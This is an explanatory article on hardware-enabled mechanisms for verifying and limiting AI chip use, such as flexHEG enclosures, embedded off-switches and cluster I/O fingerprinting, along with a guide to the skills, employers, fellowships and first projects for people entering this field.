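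Developers could train several models separately, each under the limit, and combine them into a larger system that no such count would catch. The hardware also can't detect what a result is for. Petrie and colleagues note that a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether somebody wants to repair them or exploit them.

### Four ways to add it, and how long they take

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to give AI chips these abilities. In general, the more secure ones take longer.

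| Method | Security | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Best, because an attacker would have to alter signals inside the chip | Slowest; needs new chips |
| Retrofitted hardware | An attacker can detach it more easily, so it needs a good enclosure and a secure supply chain | Faster; could work with existing chips |
| Firmware | Runs on the chip, but relies on whatever physical protection the chip already has | Fast, if the manufacturer agrees to sign it |
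| Software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) | Can verify what ran, but cannot stop an owner from running something else | Fastest |

For integrated hardware, they guess that chip companies would need one to four years to add the feature to all the leading designs. Going by Epoch AI's data, older chips without it would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. CNAS's comparable estimate, discussed above, is 5.5 to 8 years.

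The second part depends on how fast the supply of chips grows. Total Nvidia computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips already in use when a new generation launches would make up 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If growth slows, the older chips will matter for longer.

The goal was to have flexHEGs in place by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. Integrated hardware was always unlikely to meet that date. A manufacturer that started work in April 2025 would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033, and one that starts in December 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. This is why the engineering report favours the network card. According to the report, firmware or retrofits could be ready in two to four years if they prove easy to integrate. Even an immediate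 start would therefore have met the 2027 goal only if nearly everything went well.

### What exists so far

People have built some of the pieces. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. They also describe work by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security on software that uses TEEs to produce a signed record of how a developer trained a model. Petrie and colleagues cite a separate prototype that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its internal workings or showing the developer the test questions.

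None of these is a complete flexHEG. Ansari puts flexHEG verification and hardware off-switches at the same level of readiness as on-chip metering, and rates shared control, in which several governments must sign before a training run can start, as "speculative", the lowest of the four levels.

Money is part of the reason, because ARIA's commission paid for a design study, while the engineering report's roadmap of four research projects would cost between $10 million and $100 million. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple ask for a publicly backed, open research programme modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They argue largely from commercial benefits, such as protecting companies' models from theft when they export chips, which may be more persuasive than an argument based on a treaty that doesn't exist yet.

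### Tamper evidence and tamper response

Tamper-evident hardware may be enough to verify claims about past training, as long as inspectors visit and look for signs of tampering, because a government that lies about staying under a training limit benefits only until it is caught. Guaranteeing future compliance requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. Otherwise, an owner that no longer cares about being caught could open all the enclosures and train whatever it likes.

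An agreement that only exposes cheating might still last. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, states have reason to stay in if three conditions hold:

- Others would detect a defection early enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the AI race to 75% or less.
- Racing without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- Winning is worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

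If staying is worth 1, winning 1.5 and losing 0, then defecting at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1. For a government that valued winning at 2, defecting would be worth 1.35, which is better than staying. The conclusion is therefore quite sensitive to how much governments value winning.

Tamper-responsive enclosures have protected cryptographic equipment for decades. Typically, sensors in the walls detect a breach and the device erases its keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard. They found no public report of anyone breaking these products, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

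AI chips are also hard to seal up. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the enclosure. Chips also break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or almost nine a day, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. A large enclosure with spare chips inside would need to be opened less often, but a single break-in would expose more chips.

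Existing products are not enough to check what a chip computes. Recent physical attacks on commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) imply that an inspector should not rely on TEE attestations alone when the inspected party holds the hardware.

Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than complying for companies and non-state groups, and if cheating by states leaves evidence. The condition for states is roughly the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Petrie and Aarne are less confident, because a state that found a weakness could set up a systematic process for exploiting it. They also say the cost of defeating each device is hard to estimate. That cost is probably the most important unknown in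 the design, and red teams (testers who play the attacker) could start measuring it well before a full flexHEG exists.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

A single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of tiny "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as routing data, and needs a licence with an allowance, much as the whole chip does in Petrie's 2024 firmware scheme. When the allowance runs out, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless.

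The main change is that each block generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The block can therefore reject old licences without the permanent record of used licences that made the firmware scheme awkward. It checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuitry. The allowance still resets to zero when the power goes off. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the logic around them.

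Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add defences against attackers who induce errors or read secrets from a circuit's power use. Reading secrets is less of a concern for the main design, which stores none on the chip, and even blocks three times the size would use only 1.5% of the transistors.

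A more basic limit is that the blocks control whether a chip runs but cannot detect what it computes. Petrie suggests that later versions could authorise particular models or jobs. These versions would also need new chips, so they would face the same long wait as other integrated hardware. For the near term, Ansari suggests adapting existing performance counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

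### Trusting the factory

All of this assumes that the chip matches its published design. Someone at the design firm or the factory could have added a hidden flaw, which would then be in every chip of a production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ways to check for such flaws and found that no single technique provides enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks by neutral bodies, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

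Under one flexHEG proposal, inspectors could scan a random sample of guarantee processors and compare the scans with the open-source design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an alternative in which two rival blocs each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then cheat with its own processor, though either might be able to sabotage the other's chips by making the processors disagree.

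Another approach avoids the problem by not relying on any processor that both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting monitoring equipment on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The equipment would record hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all the traffic, while the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspecting side would pick some of the hashes, and the operator would have to produce matching data for a secure facility to check. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

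This is also still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design has a narrower aim than flexHEG. It would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building by cable, but it wouldn't prevent the run itself. Somebody would also have to watch the site for hidden connections.

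### Who controls the rules

Hardware that checks every advanced chip against rules that can be changed could be used for surveillance or coercion. Ansari writes that large AI companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors, authoritarian governments could abuse them, and the few countries that produce the chips could threaten to switch off everyone else's. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system of this kind "would have significant potential for abuse".

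They reply that the right design would greatly reduce the danger. A back door would be hard to hide in an open-source device that outsiders can audit. Requiring several major states to approve each rule would make it difficult for any one of them to use the rules for its own ends. They also argue that a flexHEG used only for verification gives governments no new coercive power, and that a determined state can already carry out mass surveillance without one.

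In Dalrymple's original idea, the chip would have enforced its rules without reporting anything to anyone, and the rules would have prevented later updates from adding surveillance. The 2025 overview drops both requirements because many relevant rules are too vague for a chip to check by itself and because limits on future updates are probably not feasible in early versions. Protection against misuse would then depend mainly on who holds the signing keys.

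Shared approval also has a drawback, which depends on how many signatures an update needs. If four of five governments must sign, no three can impose a rule on the others, but any two can block one. If chips stop working without a current update, two governments could shut them all down by refusing to sign. Countries outside the five would have no say in the updates.

Petrie and colleagues suggest falling back in such cases on a basic set of permitted uses that nobody can revoke, which they compare to a bill of rights. But making the set irrevocable would also prevent anyone from reliably fixing it, so any loophole would stay open for as long as the chips were in use.

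## Skills, employers and ways into the work

Few of these mechanisms exist as finished products, so much of the work is building prototypes and trying to break them. Amodo, a British hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot copies the rack's network traffic and repeats some of the computation to check the operator's claims about what it ran. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) also describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, a start-up, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan for racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including the bad ones.

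Other people assess for policymakers whether a mechanism would work at a reasonable cost, as CSET did when it compared pings with inspections. Others draft the rules or put them into practice. *Technical governance*, a career guide from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives an example of why this takes technical knowledge. The US export rules of October 2022 restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design as a restricted one, but with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold.

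### Four projects and the skills they need

Petrie and Aarne's engineering report on flexHEG divides its roadmap into four projects, which are a fairly good guide to the skills the field needs.

| Project | What it must deliver | Main skills | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A design using existing technology, with evidence that it is secure and not too disruptive | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data-centre operations | 2–10 |
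| Trustworthy guarantee processor | Advice on using existing processors, and an open-source design to build into other hardware | Chip design, chip analysis | 12–44 |
| Accurate compute graph | A language for describing jobs that run on many chips, and ways to check each operation | Applied mathematics, firmware engineering | About 24 |
| Automated guarantee checking | Algorithms that decide from the logs whether a job meets a rule | Computer science, mathematics | 14 or more |

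The four parts would take roughly 52 to 92 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining them into a working system. A budget of $10 million, the bottom of the report's range, would provide about $190,000 for each of 52 person-years. That would have to cover equipment and chip manufacturing as well as salaries, so the real cost is probably well above $10 million.

The enclosure team would start by finding out how data centres protect and maintain their machines. It would then test seals, locks and cameras under realistic conditions. It would borrow from nuclear treaties where it can, although some of the seals used under those treaties have reportedly failed. Petrie and Aarne want usable results within one to three years, which favours people who are good at adapting existing products. Somebody who has run a data centre could be as useful as a security researcher.

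The guarantee processor needs the most specialised chip designers. They would first study existing network cards, such as Nvidia's ConnectX and Amazon's Nitro, and then design a block of circuitry that other manufacturers could include in their products. Cryptographers would help too, because the block has to check digital signatures, preferably with methods that a quantum computer couldn't break, and work with hardware that encrypts at least 800 gigabits a second.

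A compute graph is a record of the calculations in a job and the data that moves between chips. Engineers would log ordinary AI jobs on real hardware, design a language that describes them concisely, and check the operator's declarations by recomputing random samples. Experience of distributed computing and familiarity with machine-learning software such as PyTorch would help. The team could build its first version on a programmable network card and leave the security requirements until later.

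Automated checking is the easiest project to begin without special equipment, because researchers can practise on compute graphs from PyTorch. The simpler checks would count the linked chips or the FLOP behind a result. Harder ones would detect whether a job uses gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a model, or whether a developer ran its safety evaluations properly. Machine-learning researchers have the most to offer here. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that its fellows work on a related problem, finding which hardware signals best distinguish training from other heavy computing when the owner is trying to disguise the training.

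### How much technical depth is enough

Two career reviews from 80,000 Hours give different impressions of how much a newcomer needs to know. According to *AI hardware*, people can pick up some hardware knowledge while doing other governance research, but the most useful expertise takes years of study or work. Many roles need less expertise than people assume, according to the technical governance review. A bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington, and being able to explain technical ideas clearly often matters more than being at the research frontier.

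Both are probably right, but about different jobs. A six-week course won't prepare anyone to design a guarantee processor. But a congressional aide who hears that a ping "verifies" a chip's location mainly needs someone to explain how little a slow reply proves, and a person can learn to do that in weeks. The danger is that someone with only this training will be asked whether an enclosure would withstand attack by a state laboratory, and will answer without the expertise to know.

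80,000 Hours considers political and bureaucratic skills as important as technical ones for policy jobs. Staff have to navigate institutions and work with people who don't share their background. Some engineers will be disappointed by how little engineering these jobs involve.

### Who employs people

CNAS, CSET, CSIS and RAND, four Washington think tanks, come up repeatedly. The paper by O'Gara and colleagues lists Gabriel Kulp, who led the RAND working paper, as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND. Other careers are harder to tie to one institution. Onni Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and the flexHEG reports for ARIA. James Petrie also wrote the workshop paper with Kulp and published his licensing and off-switch designs separately. A fair amount of the work seems to happen through fellowships and commissions, so permanent posts are probably not the only way in.

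Universities employ hardware-security researchers and train new ones, although much of their work is unrelated to AI governance. In the US government, the main employers are BIS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. According to the hardware review, it was unclear whether the government would hire AI hardware experts directly. According to the newer governance review, many hardware-focused regulatory roles are likely to open in the next few years, and the Chip Security Act would create some of that work if Congress passes it. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* is a call for information to shape a research programme that may cover secure boot and attestation for AI clusters.

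Chipmakers and cloud companies offer the most direct hardware experience. Their staff can also influence policy. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia representatives worked with Congressman Foster on technical questions about chip tracking. Start-ups and small engineering firms work more directly on the governance problem. Amodo Design's *AI Verification*, a general job advert from mid-2026, invited applications for a wide range of roles in Sheffield or London but gave no salary.

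Few people specialize in this work. 80,000 Hours estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time people were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and another 10 to 20 were working on other compute-governance projects. These figures came from asking around and include only people motivated by existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Those 10 to 20 people would have needed between two and a half and nine years to complete the four flexHEG projects, even if they had done nothing else.

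There doesn't seem to be a newer count on the same basis. The closest substitute is the attendance at a later workshop in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, which brought together about 40 people working on AI verification. This is weak evidence about growth, because attendees were not necessarily full-time workers and many specialists were presumably absent. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on the event, calls the field "still tiny" and says it is short of talent and funding. The report's list of people wanted includes data-centre network engineers, veterans of arms-control verification and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading.

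### Fellowships and grants in late 2026

Many of the entry points are short programmes with fixed application dates. This was the position in early December 2026:

- MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley, opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December. The programme runs from 1 June to 20 August and provides a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, housing and food. It has a track for systems security. The winter round closed in September.
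- GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* runs from 18 January to 9 April and pays $21,000. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States. With the start only six weeks away, most newcomers should plan for a later round.
- GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is a three-month programme for people who want to do something other than traditional research. Partner organisations propose some of the projects, and in summer 2026 these included the UK's AI Security Institute.
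- The IAPS AI Policy Fellowship named hardware-enabled mechanisms among its fields for 2026, according to the listing site Opportunities for Africans. That round closed on 2 February 2026, so a 2027 round on the same calendar would close in about two months.
- The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Hardware Assurance Programme* listing describes six days in Cambridge for 20 engineers, researchers and students, with a £1,500 stipend and the chance of up to $10,000 for further work. Applications closed on 7 June 2026.

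Grants are harder to find. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, offered $2 million to $10 million in total for prototypes, enclosures, security testing, workshops and an organisation to build flexHEGs. Even the full $10 million would only have matched the low end of Petrie and Aarne's budget for flexHEG alone. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. If the government agrees, its money could matter more than any of these programmes.

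### Routes from different starting points

Experienced chip and security engineers have the shortest route into the field. 80,000 Hours says some can move straight into senior research or policy roles, especially if they already know some AI governance. For its systems-security track, MATS looks for depth in at least one area, such as cryptography, low-level software or hardware security, and prefers but doesn't require machine-learning knowledge. According to MATS's *Systems Security*, fellows finish with something concrete, such as a prototype defence, a demonstrated attack or a proposed verification protocol.

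Engineers also move into government. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Alexander Koch, who has worked on embedded systems and machine learning, on the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Another fellow, Daniel Reichert, went from designing cryptographic systems at LinkedIn to the office of Senator Ron Wyden. Engineers who don't want to change jobs can help by answering researchers' questions, which takes a few hours and is a good way to find out whether the problems interest them.

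80,000 Hours suggests that hardware graduates with no work experience build skills in industry first, ideally on AI chips at a company such as Nvidia, or perhaps in academia. That is sensible for anyone who wants to design a guarantee processor. Graduates more interested in policy may not need to wait, because according to the same review, a hardware education can be enough to give them a significant advantage when starting a governance career in Washington. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* describes a mixed route, in which Severin Field took a master's in computer science, worked on AI software at Intel and completed MATS before joining the fellowship.

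A policy researcher can reasonably aim to follow a machine-learning paper and know which questions to take to an engineer, without becoming a chip designer. Some open problems are mostly political. For example, one of MIRI's sample projects is to study which confidence-building measures from past arms-control treaties could help distrustful countries halt AI development before verification technology is ready. 80,000 Hours says that one substantial, widely read analysis of a technical policy issue can quickly establish its author as a credible voice. Writing it with an engineer would reduce the risk of becoming known for a mistake.

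Computer engineering is the safest degree for a student to choose, since chip companies typically require it or something close to it. Electrical engineering also fits, and a master's may help. Courses in security and cryptography would be worth adding to either. But 80,000 Hours is unsure whether somebody with no relevant skills should choose AI hardware, unless they are especially excited about it or likely to be unusually good at it. Public money may create more engineering jobs in some countries. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* includes £120 million to help British companies design and test new AI chips, though this funding has no particular connection to governance.

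### A small first project

One example project is to test how accurately reply times can reveal a computer's location. One person could do it in a few weekends with rented cloud machines.

1. Rent a machine in Frankfurt to act as the landmark, and others in eight or ten cities where the cloud company publishes its locations.
2. Send each machine 1,000 random numbers to sign and return, spread over several days, and keep the fastest reply.
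3. Convert each time into a maximum distance, once using the speed of light in fibre and once using its speed in a vacuum.
4. Compare these distances with the real ones and report the error for every city, including the embarrassing ones.
5. Repeat the test from a second landmark, and then with a deliberate delay on some of the machines.

London is about 640 km from Frankfurt. If the fastest reply takes 14 milliseconds, the fibre calculation gives a limit of 1,400 km, which is 760 km more than the real distance, and the vacuum calculation gives 2,100 km. Longview wanted prototypes accurate to within about 100 to 500 km, so this result would fall short, and the next step would be to try a landmark closer to London. If a limit were shorter than the real distance, the published location might be wrong or another machine might be answering.

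The project would not test whether an AI chip can protect its key, because ordinary software on the rented machines would sign the replies. Longview lists a similar weakness in an early prototype, which relied on the server's main processor. Still, a two-page summary that a congressional aide could understand would show an employer that the applicant does careful technical work and can explain its limits.

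### Drawbacks

The work pays less than jobs in industry. 80,000 Hours says AI companies pay technical staff much more than think tanks or governments do, and that the gap widens with seniority. GovAI's Washington stipend is equivalent to about $84,000 a year, which may suit a recent graduate but would be a large pay cut for most senior chip engineers. Jobs that depend on grants, short contracts or political appointments are also less secure.

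Some US government roles require citizenship, and military and intelligence work often requires a security clearance, which is slow and difficult to get. Foreign applicants still have some good alternatives, such as MATS, which pays for a J-1 exchange visa if a fellow needs one, and Amodo, whose jobs are in Britain.

Timing is a bigger problem for students than for working engineers. Someone who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031, four years after the target date for flexHEGs. Researchers who spoke to 80,000 Hours for the hardware review saw a strong need for hardware experts at the time but were less sure there would be one five years later. But hardware built into new chips could easily take until the early 2030s, and somebody will have to test and maintain whatever gets built. The case for joining is strongest for people who already have the skills. A degree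 aimed at this work probably makes sense for a student only if it would still be a good choice without AI governance.

The work could also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that hardware experts might speed up AI by making chips cheaper or more effective, that restricting access to chips could raise international tensions or concentrate power, and that bad actors could exploit monitoring tools. These risks vary by job. An engineer who makes Nvidia's next chip faster contributes directly to AI progress, while one who tries to break into a tamper-evident enclosure contributes very little to it. Operating licences carry more risk of concentrating power, so anyone building one should want to know early who will hold the signing keys.

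People usually respond to worries about money and timing by saying that the skills keep their value elsewhere. Hardware experience is in demand generally, and Longview noted in 2025 that AI companies were hiring hardware-security specialists to protect their models from theft. An engineer therefore has good options for other work, though a policy specialist who knows one mechanism and one bill very well has fewer. Those options don't address the worry about harm, because some of the best-paid alternatives involve making AI chips faster. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who take industry jobs to build experience save more than usual so they can afford to leave.
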